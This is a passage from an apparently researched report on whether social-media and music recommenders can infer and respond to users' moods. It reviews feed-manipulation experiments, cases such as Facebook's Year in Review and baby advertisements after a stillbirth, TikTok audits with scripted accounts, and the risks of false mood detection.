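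These results support ContextSim's main purpose of testing recommenders before real people use them. Bougie and colleagues also report that settings they tuned in the simulation improved engagement on a live service. But none of this shows that the simulated moods are right, because the film data contain ratings and dates but no record of feelings. A simulated Ruth could be sad on an evening when the real Ruth was content and still choose the same films, because her taste had not changed.

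The difficulty applies to any simulation, however realistic. Its designers, or the language model they use, must supply a rule that links mood to behaviour, and nobody knows the real rule. If every simulated user watches longer when happy, a detector will learn that a long watch means a good mood, and testing it in the simulation won't reveal that some real people do the opposite. Simulations can still catch some failures, because a detector that can't recover moods even when the simulation's designers wrote the rules is unlikely to work on real people.

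### A forecast of the listener's mood

*MeloTune* describes an app, available for the iPhone, that tries to choose music for the mood a listener will be in five minutes from now. Every five minutes, it estimates the listener's valence and energy on scales from 0 to 99, along with how fast each is changing. If a listener's energy is 60 and falling by 4 points a minute, the app chooses music for an energy of 40. It replaces the playlist if the new target differs from the old one by more than 15 points on either scale and the model's confidence is high enough.

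The model was trained on 204 listening sessions by the app's developer. On sessions held back for testing, its estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points for valence and 18.2 for energy. The average error for energy is therefore larger than the change that triggers a new playlist. The test compared the estimates with states recorded in the app's log, which may not be the listener's own reports. The test sessions also came from the developer, so they don't show how well the model works for anyone else.

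MeloTune also estimates how strongly each listener responds to different kinds of music. It treats a skip in the first 15 seconds as an error in its estimate of how activating the song would be, and uses the listener's stated mood, if there is one, to decide whether the song was too lively or not lively enough. It adjusts its estimates separately for each genre and time of day, and applies the full adjustment after 20 signals. In one afternoon and evening with a single listener, it collected 22 signals about pop and lowered its estimate of how activating pop was for that person. But the listener may have been tired of those songs. The app's "confidence" in an adjustment depends on how many signals it has collected, even if it has misinterpreted them.

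The developer reports that in the evenings, the app often predicted a drop in energy that the listener then confirmed on the mood dial. Most people wind down in the evening, so the time of day alone might have predicted the same drop. A planned study of about ten listeners would be a better test. It would compare the app's forecasts with the moods listeners enter, and measure whether planning five minutes ahead leads to fewer skips than choosing music for the current mood estimate. The study would be more informative if it also compared these forecasts with one that assumes each listener's mood stays where they last set it.

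## Experiments that change a feed and measure how people feel

A recommender can improve someone's mood only if its choice of posts affects how people feel. To test this, researchers change the feed for a randomly chosen part of a group and compare how those people feel with how the rest feel. The results also matter for inferring mood. If hostile posts make Ruth angrier, an estimate of her mood based on her tenth minute in the app partly measures the effect of the posts she was shown in the first nine.

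### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of people's feeds. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the test, which involved 689,003 users. One experiment targeted friends' posts that contained a positive word, and another targeted those with a negative word. The software dropped each such post with a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on the user. Each experiment had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random.

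The researchers did not ask anyone how they felt. Software counted the emotional words in participants' own posts that week, as a percentage of all the words they wrote:

| Posts that Facebook hid | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

People who posted wrote about 200 words each on average, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a random person whose feed had lost positive posts would write less positively than a random person in the control group about 50.6 per cent of the time, so nobody could tell from one person's posts which group they were in.

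Kramer and colleagues argue that even tiny effects matter on a network of Facebook's size, where they could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That claim is fair for the words people post, but the study is weaker evidence about their moods. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact, without feeling any worse. The researchers argue that mimicry alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words when Facebook hid negative posts, but tact could also explain this, because good news seems less out of place in a feed with fewer complaints.

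Participants did not know they were in an experiment. Kramer and colleagues maintained that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Cornell University, where two of the researchers were based, decided that the project fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, later accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US federal rules on human research, but called it "a matter of concern" that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

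Later researchers recruited volunteers to install a browser extension. An extension can copy or rearrange a feed without the company's help, and it lets researchers ask people directly how they feel. But it limits these studies to people who use social media on a computer.

### Twitter's ranking, rated tweet by tweet

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all of the tweets in random order, reporting how angry, sad, anxious and happy each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

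Tweets from the engagement ranking made readers feel more of all four emotions. Anger rose most, by 0.27 standard deviations, while anxiety and happiness each rose by 0.12 and sadness by 0.09. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would make its reader angrier than a random recent tweet about 58 per cent of the time. For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, since companies test rankings partly by whether users come back.

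These ratings measure emotional responses to single tweets, not how someone would feel after a whole session, in which one infuriating tweet might outweigh nine dull ones. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas on Twitter they could have scrolled past some.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets left readers less angry, sad and anxious, and happier, than the ones chosen by the engagement ranking. Some of that improvement was almost inevitable, because readers reported their feelings and preferences at the same time, and were unlikely to ask for more of a tweet that had just annoyed them. The simulated feed was also less partisan, but mostly because people had rejected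 tweets from their political opponents.

### Hostile political posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed what people saw as they browsed X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans in the United States whose feeds contained at least 5 per cent political posts.

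A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, it added about eleven hostile posts per person per day.

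A few times a day, a short survey appeared among the posts and asked how strongly the person felt two emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Emotion | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sad | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Calm or excited | No significant change | No significant change |

A change of 5 points is a fifth of the distance between "a little" (25) and "moderately" (50). That is small for one person, but it came from reordering posts without telling participants what had changed, and 74 per cent of them said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience.

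The survey's place in the feed affects how to interpret these numbers. In the first experiment, the extension put the survey where a hostile post was or had been. The control group therefore answered just after seeing such a post, while the others answered at the same point without having just seen it. In the second, the survey came straight after an inserted post. The study thus measured mostly the immediate reaction to one post, which helps explain why adding eleven hostile posts a day changed anger as much as removing nearly all of them.

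The day after the experiment ended, participants reported how often they had felt various emotions on social media over the past week. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects were probably short-lived. They may be right, but the later survey used a different question and a coarser scale, and it relied on participants' memories of a whole week, so it could have missed a modest lasting effect.

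The two experiments also found no significant change in time on X, visits, posts, replies, likes or reposts. This may be the study's most important result for inferring mood, because a company that tracked only these measures would have had little sign that people's anger had changed. Likes and reposts did move slightly in the expected direction, so a larger sample might have revealed small differences.

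### Six months on three platforms

A week may be too short for a better feed to improve someone's general well-being. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved toxic posts down. A third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

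The new rankings did not detectably change well-being, which the researchers measured with five statements such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". They also found no significant effect on negative emotions. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, so the rankings had some influence on what people thought.

People's reported experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the news ranking and the ranking that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that negative news and unwelcome opinions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that people found meaningful.

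The experiment had limited control over people's feeds because it could not alter phone apps, and volunteers qualified if they did as little as 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. Only 3,739 of them answered the final survey. Any effect on well-being could have been too diluted to detect.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. A company that treated longer use as a sign of better experiences would have drawn opposite conclusions about the same set of rankings depending on the platform.

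### Why a feed might learn to show people what annoys them

A study by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other universities attracted wide coverage in 2026 as an explanation for annoying feeds. The study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values of 715 American X users with those expressed in their feeds. Participants rated how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model scored posts for the same values.

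Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But from those posts, X's algorithm tended to select ones expressing values that its users held less strongly (a correlation of −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

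Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted material that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, yet code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If each reply counted for 27 points and every other action for one, replies would contribute about twice as many points as everything else combined. If many of the replies are arguments, the recommender will learn to show people more posts to argue with. In Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, Epstein explains that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure.

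The explanation is plausible, but the study was not a randomised experiment and did not measure feelings. The evidence on people's own engagement comes from 961 actions by 149 participants, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the study found that X may favour posts that incite anger. That goes beyond the study's data, since a person can disagree with a post without being angry about it. The report also quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying the company has since cut recommendations of "anger bait" by an order of magnitude.

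One possible remedy is to let people choose which values their feed favours. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested such controls with groups of 141 and 250 people. The new feeds fitted their values and differed substantially from their usual ones. Stanford University (2026) reports that the team has built a browser extension for these controls, though Epstein warns that it could create feeds that only echo people's tastes. Because the controls use people's values and not their moods, they would rank Ruth's feed the same way before and after her brother's call.

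### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Engagement can also change what a recommender does after an experiment ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. Between 1:00 and 5:00 a.m., the platform raised the scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, people who got the boosted videos increased their late-night use by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent compared with a randomly chosen control group. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

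According to Luo and colleagues, this happened because the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign showed them these videos, and they watched. The recommender then updated its estimate of their tastes and showed them more celebrity videos after the campaign.

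The platform did not measure viewers' moods or sleep, so the extra use may have been enjoyable, regrettable or both. But the campaign shows how a rule based on someone's situation can go wrong when the recommender learns from the response. Similarly, if a feed offered Ruth comforting videos on bad evenings and she watched them, it might raise its estimate of her interest in videos about grief and keep showing them after she had recovered.

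### Posts that upset people and still matter to them

A feed can make people angrier or sadder and still serve them well, because they want to know about wars, redundancies and friends' bereavements. Kelly and Sharot gave a similar reason for not labelling web pages by feeling alone. A recommender that minimised sadness would hide the videos about losing a parent even if Ruth found them helpful.

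The results from Twitter partly support this reply. Although the engagement ranking made readers angrier, they rated its tweets slightly higher overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But its political tweets, which raised anger most, scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, so the reply is weak for those tweets.

Even the overall preference is weak support, because it combines responses to different tweets. Readers may have liked the tweets that made them happy and disliked those that made them angry. To test the reply properly, researchers would need to count how often readers said a tweet upset them but wanted more like it. The survey asked both questions about every tweet, so the data should allow this.

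Engagement can't show whether a feed makes people feel better or worse. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the service than a chronological feed did, but users in the 2023 study preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed.

### Which feelings moved, and for how long

The experiments used different scales, so their effects are only roughly comparable:

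| Change to the feed | Feeling or proxy | Effect | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012: fewer positive posts | Positive words in people's own posts | −0.02 SD | During the week |
| Twitter, 2023: engagement ranking instead of newest first | Anger | +0.27 SD | After each tweet |
| Twitter, 2023: same comparison | Sadness, anxiety, happiness | +0.09 to +0.12 SD | After each tweet |
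| X, 2024: fewer hostile political posts | Anger, sadness | −5.1 and −3.7 points out of 100 | While browsing |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25: five new rankings | General well-being | None detected | Before the election and about ten weeks later |

Of the emotions measured, anger changed the most in the experiments on both Twitter and X. This may be partly because the researchers chose to study political posts, which are especially likely to cause anger. A feed of videos about bereavement might mainly affect sadness, and one full of luxury holidays might mainly affect envy.

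The experiments found clear effects only when they asked people right away how they felt, not when they asked about the past week or two. Either the feelings fade quickly, or broad questions can't detect them among everything else in someone's life. Asking people again an hour after they closed the app would help separate these explanations, but none of the experiments did. They show that ranking can change people's immediate emotional responses, but not whether it can change a mood that lasts all evening.

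Effects on political attitudes seem to last longer. The day after the X experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts still felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes another experiment, with nearly 5,000 X users, in which turning on the algorithmic feed made political opinions more conservative. The change persisted after people went back to a chronological feed.

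Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok, in a commentary quoted by the science news service EurekAlert!. Their warning applies here because none of the experiments that measured feelings altered a short-video feed.

### Testing a feed that adapts to mood

None of these experiments tested a feed that responds to a person's current mood. The new rankings applied the same rules regardless of mood, and the researchers did not report whether the effects depended on how people felt when they opened the app.

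Some users believe their feeds already adapt to their mood. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, a 23-year-old student describes seeing more depressing posts at night and adds, "It also seems to change depending on my mood." The feed may be responding to what she watches when she is sad, but she would have the same impression if the feed were making her sad, or if she noticed gloomy posts more when she already felt low.

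A fair test would also compare the adaptive feed with one that is gentler for everyone. Suppose hiding hostile posts lowers Ruth's anger by 5 points in any session, and she is in a low mood in 15 per cent of her sessions. Hiding them only in those sessions would lower her average anger by 0.75 points, while always hiding them would lower it by 5 points and require no mood detector.

Adapting a feed to a user's mood helps only if the best choice of posts depends on her mood. If hostile posts raised her anger by 3 points on ordinary evenings and 15 on bad ones, she might accept the smaller increase to follow political arguments but not the larger one. Hiding the posts only on bad evenings would then suit her best.

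Researchers could ask participants how they feel before they see the first post, then randomly assign them to the usual feed, a gentler feed, a feed that uses their stated mood, or one that guesses their mood from behaviour. They would ask about mood again at the end of the session and the next morning, and would also ask whether participants were glad to have seen the posts. Comparing the feed that uses stated mood with the one that guesses it would show how much harm wrong guesses do.

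If adapting the feed improved mood by 0.05 standard deviations compared with a gentler feed, such a test would need about 6,300 people per group to detect the difference, according to a standard calculation with one rating per person. Repeated ratings would reduce that number. Recruiting that many people would be expensive for a university, but a platform that already surveys tens of thousands of users could run the test as part of its normal testing.

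## Case reports and audits of feeds that missed a user's situation

Until someone runs such a test, most of the evidence on what happens when software misses a change in a person's life comes from people who have experienced it and from researchers who set up accounts to imitate them.

### Facebook's Year in Review

In December 2014, Facebook was promoting Year in Review, an album its software assembled from a user's photos and posts. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) explains that he had avoided making one because his daughter Rebecca had died that year, on her sixth birthday. On Christmas Eve, an advertisement for the album appeared in his feed anyway, with her photograph and the line "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" The advertisement kept returning, each time with a new party background.

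Facebook's software had counted the likes and comments on Meyer's photos. PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014) explains that the software chose pictures by popularity, whatever the circumstances behind them. It had no record of why people had pressed "like". Meyer points out that a photo can collect likes because it is hilarious, astounding or heartbreaking, and that software can't easily distinguish these reasons.

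One reader replied that Facebook could skip any photo if words such as "sorry" or "condolences" appeared in a tenth of the comments. That would probably have worked for Meyer, but not for another reader. His album featured a holiday picture of himself, his wife and the man she later left him for, and friends had no reason to offer condolences when he posted it.

Even if a filter recognised every loss, Facebook would still have to guess what each person wanted. One reader's album began and ended with pictures of her late father. They startled and hurt her, but she posted the album to share what had happened. Another reader, whose mother had died in February, was upset that her album started in the spring and left the death out.

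Meyer therefore proposed that, rather than improve its detection, Facebook ask users whether they wanted to look back before showing them the picture, with "never again" as one of the answers. MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014) covered the case within days, and the product manager, Jonathan Gheller, apologised to Meyer. In October 2015 Facebook let users exclude particular people and dates from On This Day, a similar feature that brings back old posts. This helps people who find the setting, but a bereaved person still has to look for it.

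### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a journalist at *The Washington Post*, was pregnant in 2018 and had given advertisers plenty of evidence of it by using hashtags such as #babybump on Instagram and clicking on maternity clothes. In November, her son was stillborn. When she came home from hospital and picked up her phone for distraction, she still saw advertisements for baby products.

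In an open letter that the NZ Herald reprinted, Brockell describes trying to stop the ads. She clicked "I don't want to see this ad" and gave the reason "It's not relevant to me". She then saw ads for nursing bras, and concluded that the software had inferred from her answer that she had given birth to a healthy baby. She may be right, but an advertiser who had estimated her due date would also have switched to nursing bras at about that time, whatever she clicked. Either way, she could not use the button to say what had happened. She also told BuzzFeed News, in *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, that a credit company had emailed her about tracking her son's credit.

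Her case differs from Meyer's because the companies did have evidence of the loss. *Woman slams social media firms for baby ads after stillbirth* reports her argument that firms clever enough to detect a pregnancy should also have detected its end. She had searched for "baby not moving", stopped posting for three days, and then announced the death in a post containing the word "stillborn". Friends replied with about 200 crying faces. The searches and the posts were on different companies' services, so perhaps no company had all of this evidence. But the announcement alone would have been enough to detect the loss, and it is far clearer evidence than any pattern of clicks.

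Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, apologised to Brockell and told her about a setting that hides parenting advertisements. The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth* (2018) says that the setting covered only alcohol, pets and parenting at the time. After Brockell used it, she saw an advertisement about adoption. Another bereaved mother, Anna England-Kerr, had complained of the same problem. Facebook told Romper that it had fixed a bug in the setting and was still improving the models that recognise such advertisements.

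Newser's *She Lost Her Pregnancy, Says Meta Is Making It Worse* (2025) summarises a BBC report on a woman who saw baby advertisements for weeks after losing a pregnancy, even though she had marked some of them as spam. The list of advertising topics that users could hide included chocolate and wrestling, but not pregnancy.

Brockell told Good Morning America that the companies had turned the advertisements on without being asked, and she wanted similar triggers, not just a setting, to turn them off. This is a better idea for advertisements than for a whole feed, because removing them by mistake does much less harm than failing to remove them. Someone who posts about a friend's stillbirth might stop seeing some advertisements for prams, while a grieving parent whose post goes undetected would see them every day. The trigger would also act on an event that the user has announced, so the company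 would not have to infer how anyone feels.

### Test accounts that lingered on sad videos

Meyer's and Brockell's activity histories came from happier months. Journalists and campaigners have looked at the reverse case, in which a user views sad content and the feed shows more of it.

*The Wall Street Journal* published the best-known audit in July 2021. Its reporters ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, each with an age and a location. The accounts expressed interests only by pausing on certain videos or watching them again. The reporters programmed one account to linger on sad videos. After it had watched 224 videos, which took about 36 minutes, 93 per cent of the videos it received from then on were about sadness or depression.

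Amnesty International ran a larger test for *Driven into Darkness* (2023) with two research groups that audit algorithms. They used more than 30 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours on the app, almost half of the videos shown to accounts that showed an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful. Accounts that showed no such interest received about a tenth as many. When researchers scrolled by hand and rewatched videos about mental health, their feeds changed much sooner. In 2025 Amnesty repeated the manual test in France with three accounts.

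| Audit | Accounts | Viewing time | Content of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, 2021 | 1 of more than 100 | 36 minutes | 93% about sadness or depression from then on |
| Amnesty, 2023, automated | More than 30 | 5–6 hours | Almost half about mental health and potentially harmful |
| Amnesty, 2023, by hand | Accounts in three countries | 3–20 minutes | More than half about mental health struggles |
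| Amnesty, 2025, by hand | 3 | 15–20 minutes | Almost all about mental health, up to half of it sad or depressive |

The percentages aren't comparable, because a video about sadness isn't necessarily harmful, and Amnesty's category could include a psychologist's advice. The comparison with uninterested accounts is the most useful result, because it shows that TikTok recommended the extra videos in response to the accounts' behaviour and doesn't just show them to every 13-year-old.

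TikTok told the *Journal* that the newspaper's bots did not behave like real people, who have varied interests. In 2025, it said that Amnesty had ignored how people use the app and had designed the test to reach a predetermined result.

A small invented model shows how much this objection matters. Suppose a feed starts with 10 per cent sad videos, and at each update the recommender sets their share to match their share of the user's watch time. A script watches each sad video for 30 seconds and every other video for 2 seconds. A person with wider interests also watches each sad video for 30 seconds, but watches the others for 20.

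| Viewer | Sad videos at the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 10% | 63% | 96% |
| Person | 10% | 14% | 20% |

TikTok is therefore right that a script that lingers on only one subject greatly exaggerates the speed of the change. But the person's feed also gets sadder, and after ten updates it would be more than 85 per cent sad if nothing else intervened. In practice, people get bored with a subject, and recommenders limit repetition. TikTok said in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid showing a series of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and break-ups. Amnesty's later results suggest that these limits were not enough for an account that lingers almost entirely on such videos.

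A scripted account is good evidence of how ranking responds to dwell time, because the researchers know exactly what the account did and that only the script caused it. It can't show how the videos make anyone feel, or what most users receive, since nobody knows how many people watch the way the script does. The script also has no mood, so these audits don't prove that TikTok "knows" when someone is depressed, as some people claim. A student writing an essay on depression could linger on the same videos and get the same feed.

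### What real users receive

In *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*, Hedrih (2026) reports a survey in which about one in three secondary school students in England said they had come across self-harm content online in the past month. Most had never looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. They may still have lingered on related videos, which few people would remember or count as looking.

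*Blurring the Boundaries* avoids that problem by using viewing records from a month of real TikTok feeds, with an average of 5,871 videos per participant. On average, 3.3 per cent of the videos in a feed were about recovering from an eating disorder and 1.2 per cent promoted eating disorders, which is very different from the feeds in the audits. Participants with more severe symptoms did not receive significantly more of either kind.

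But people who received many recovery videos also tended to receive many that promoted eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for how much TikTok each person received. One explanation is that the recommender detected an interest in eating disorders but not whether the person wanted videos about recovery or videos promoting the disorders. Someone trying to get well would then receive harmful videos because of their interest in helpful ones. Similarly, Ruth could watch a video about coping with a parent's illness and then receive despairing ones.

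The University of Minnesota's *How is TikTok affecting our mental health?* describes interviews in which people who were struggling found the feed both a haven and a hindrance. Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok's Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health* describes a larger study, now under way, in which Munmun De Choudhury will audit the recommender with data from more than 10,000 adolescents. The audit should show how often ordinary viewing leads to feeds like those of the test accounts.

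### Depressive symptoms and personalised feeds

In June 2026, Carole Leung, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Dallas, and her colleagues published a study in *Computers in Human Behavior* that compared people's own feeds with their depressive symptoms and brain activity. The study, *Neural emotional processing of personally recommended short-video content and depressive symptoms*, drew attention that August. epocrates summarises it for doctors in *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026).

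The 60 participants were psychology students with an average age of 20, most of them women. Each watched one set of short videos from their own TikTok or Instagram account and another from new accounts with no viewing history. The researchers sorted the recommended videos by subject and rated those about friends and partners, roughly a fifth of the total, as positive, neutral or negative. While participants watched, EEG recorded the left-right balance of alpha activity, which the EE-Motion music recommender also uses to estimate valence.

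Students with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive relationship videos in their feeds, and more negative and neutral ones, even after the researchers controlled for sex and total screen time. While these students watched their own feeds, their brain activity also leaned towards the pattern associated with negative emotion. This did not happen during the generic videos, which suggests that students with more symptoms were not simply reacting negatively to everything on the screen.

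The study can't separate the effect of the feed from the effect of the user's choices, because it sampled each feed once, after the recommender had learned from months or years of viewing. Gloomy videos about relationships may have made some students feel worse, or students who already felt low may have lingered on such videos, as the test accounts did. A painful break-up could also have caused both the symptoms and the viewing.

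Separate evidence suggests that choice plays a part. Hasan, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content*, tested 838 people on a simulated social network similar to Twitter. Those with more depressive symptoms had a stronger preference for posts containing cognitive distortions, which are unrealistic and overly negative ways of thinking. A recommender that learned from those preferences would supply more such posts without detecting depression.

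The Dallas study's small size is another reason for caution. With 60 people and two other factors to allow for, a correlation must reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, and a correlation of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.5. The study also compared different people rather than the same person's good and bad evenings. Participants liked their own recommendations more than the generic videos, and on average their brain activity was no more negative while they watched the recommendations. Leung's team is now collecting data on 13- to 16-year-olds for a possible long-term study. Following the same people could show whether the feed or the symptoms change first, but only an experiment that altered some of the feeds could properly test whether the feed is responsible for the symptoms.

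### Late nights, resets and topic limits

Several remedies work the same way for everyone, so a company can offer them without inferring anyone's mood. The simplest is a prompt at bedtime, and there seems to be a need for one. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of American teenagers in which users of TikTok and Instagram reported much more disruption to their sleep than users of YouTube, though teenagers who sleep badly may be more likely to turn to those apps at night.

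TikTok interrupts teenagers' feeds after 10 p.m. with a guided meditation, and shows a second prompt that is harder to dismiss if they carry on. The company said in 2025 that 98 per cent of teenagers in its test had left the feature on, which shows that they tolerated it but doesn't show whether they slept. Luo and colleagues found that celebrity videos urging people to rest led the recommender to show more celebrities. A full-screen prompt does at least avoid this problem, because it is not a video that the recommender can learn to promote.

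*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which researchers told some participants to keep their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. These participants' mental health did not improve, but most of them exceeded the limit, so the experiments are better evidence against telling people to cut back than against cutting back itself. The results are still discouraging for any remedy that depends on willpower late in the evening.

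A reset changes what the feed contains rather than how long people watch it. TikTok has let users reset their feeds since 2023, and Instagram began testing a similar option in 2024. Leung's team recommends resetting a stale account and then following people who post positive things. A reset could have helped Meyer or Brockell, whose lives had changed since their data was collected, if it had also covered albums and advertisements. It is less promising for someone who still lingers on sad videos, since the *Journal*'s account began with no history and its feed filled with them in 36 minutes. A reset also deletes everything the recommender has learned, so Ruth would lose her cookery videos along with those about illness.

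For narrower controls, the best evidence comes from YouTube. Mozilla (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, recruited 22,722 people who installed a browser extension. When they rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, none. The researchers then counted how many similar videos YouTube recommended afterwards:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
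|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective button left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place, and "not interested", the button people would most naturally use for a painful subject, had almost no effect. YouTube objected that its controls are deliberately designed not to block whole topics or viewpoints. That policy is reasonable for politics but not for someone who has just lost a baby. The newer written controls let users name the subject, but nobody has yet published a comparable test of them.

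Interventions may also help people change what they choose. After a single brief one, participants in the experiment by Hasan and colleagues engaged less with distorted posts. A feed that learns from engagement would presumably then recommend fewer of them, but the experiment used a simulated network and did not test this. More broadly, Australia has proposed a law that would let users opt out of recommendation algorithms altogether (Mineo, 2026, *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*).

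### Wrongly deciding that someone is sad

Software built to notice suffering like Meyer's and Brockell's would also flag people who are fine, probably more often than it would miss people who are suffering. Suppose a detector correctly flags 70 per cent of Ruth's low-mood sessions and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest, which would be much better than the phone studies achieved. If 15 per cent of her sessions are low, it flags 10.5 per cent of all sessions correctly and 17 per cent wrongly, so about six in ten of its alarms are false.

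How much this matters depends on what the company does next. Showing Ruth a few gentler videos would do her little harm, but hiding news about her father's illness could harm her a lot. Facebook has used software since 2017 to look for posts that suggest a risk of suicide, and its staff sometimes ask the police to check on the writer. A false alarm can frighten someone badly, although missing a real risk can be far worse. Facebook's software analyzes what people write, and it would be reckless to ask the police to check on someone because of what they watched.

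A wrong guess can also influence how people see themselves. The psychiatrist Aiken (2026), in *How "Dr. TikTok" Suggests a Diagnosis*, discusses a study in which TikTok recommended ADHD and autism videos to users who had never searched for either condition. Some people first recognise a real condition this way, but others may start to see ordinary restlessness as a symptom and linger on more such videos, which would seem to confirm the recommender's guess. A stored label such as "depressed" could also leak or reach an insurer, even if it was never true.

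Correct guesses about a user's mood can be used to harm them. The 2017 Facebook document about teenagers caused alarm because the company seemed to be offering advertisers the chance to reach young people when they felt worst. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor whom Mineo interviewed, defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, and argues for a legal right not to be manipulated. A gambling company that paid to show Ruth advertisements on her bad evenings would clearly be manipulating her, since it would be reaching her when she was least able to reflect.

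Claims about how easily platforms can exploit depression still need to be checked individually. Psychiatric News describes research in which likes encouraged posting more in people with anxious depression than in others. The effects were tiny, around 0.01 to 0.02 on a standardised scale, and likes had the opposite effect on many users. A company that arranged more likes for depressed users to keep them posting would gain very little from most of them.

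A ban on mood labels would not prevent all exploitation, however, because a recommender can adapt to Ruth's bad evenings without labeling them. Regulators would have to examine what the feed shows people during such periods, which would require users' own reports of their moods.
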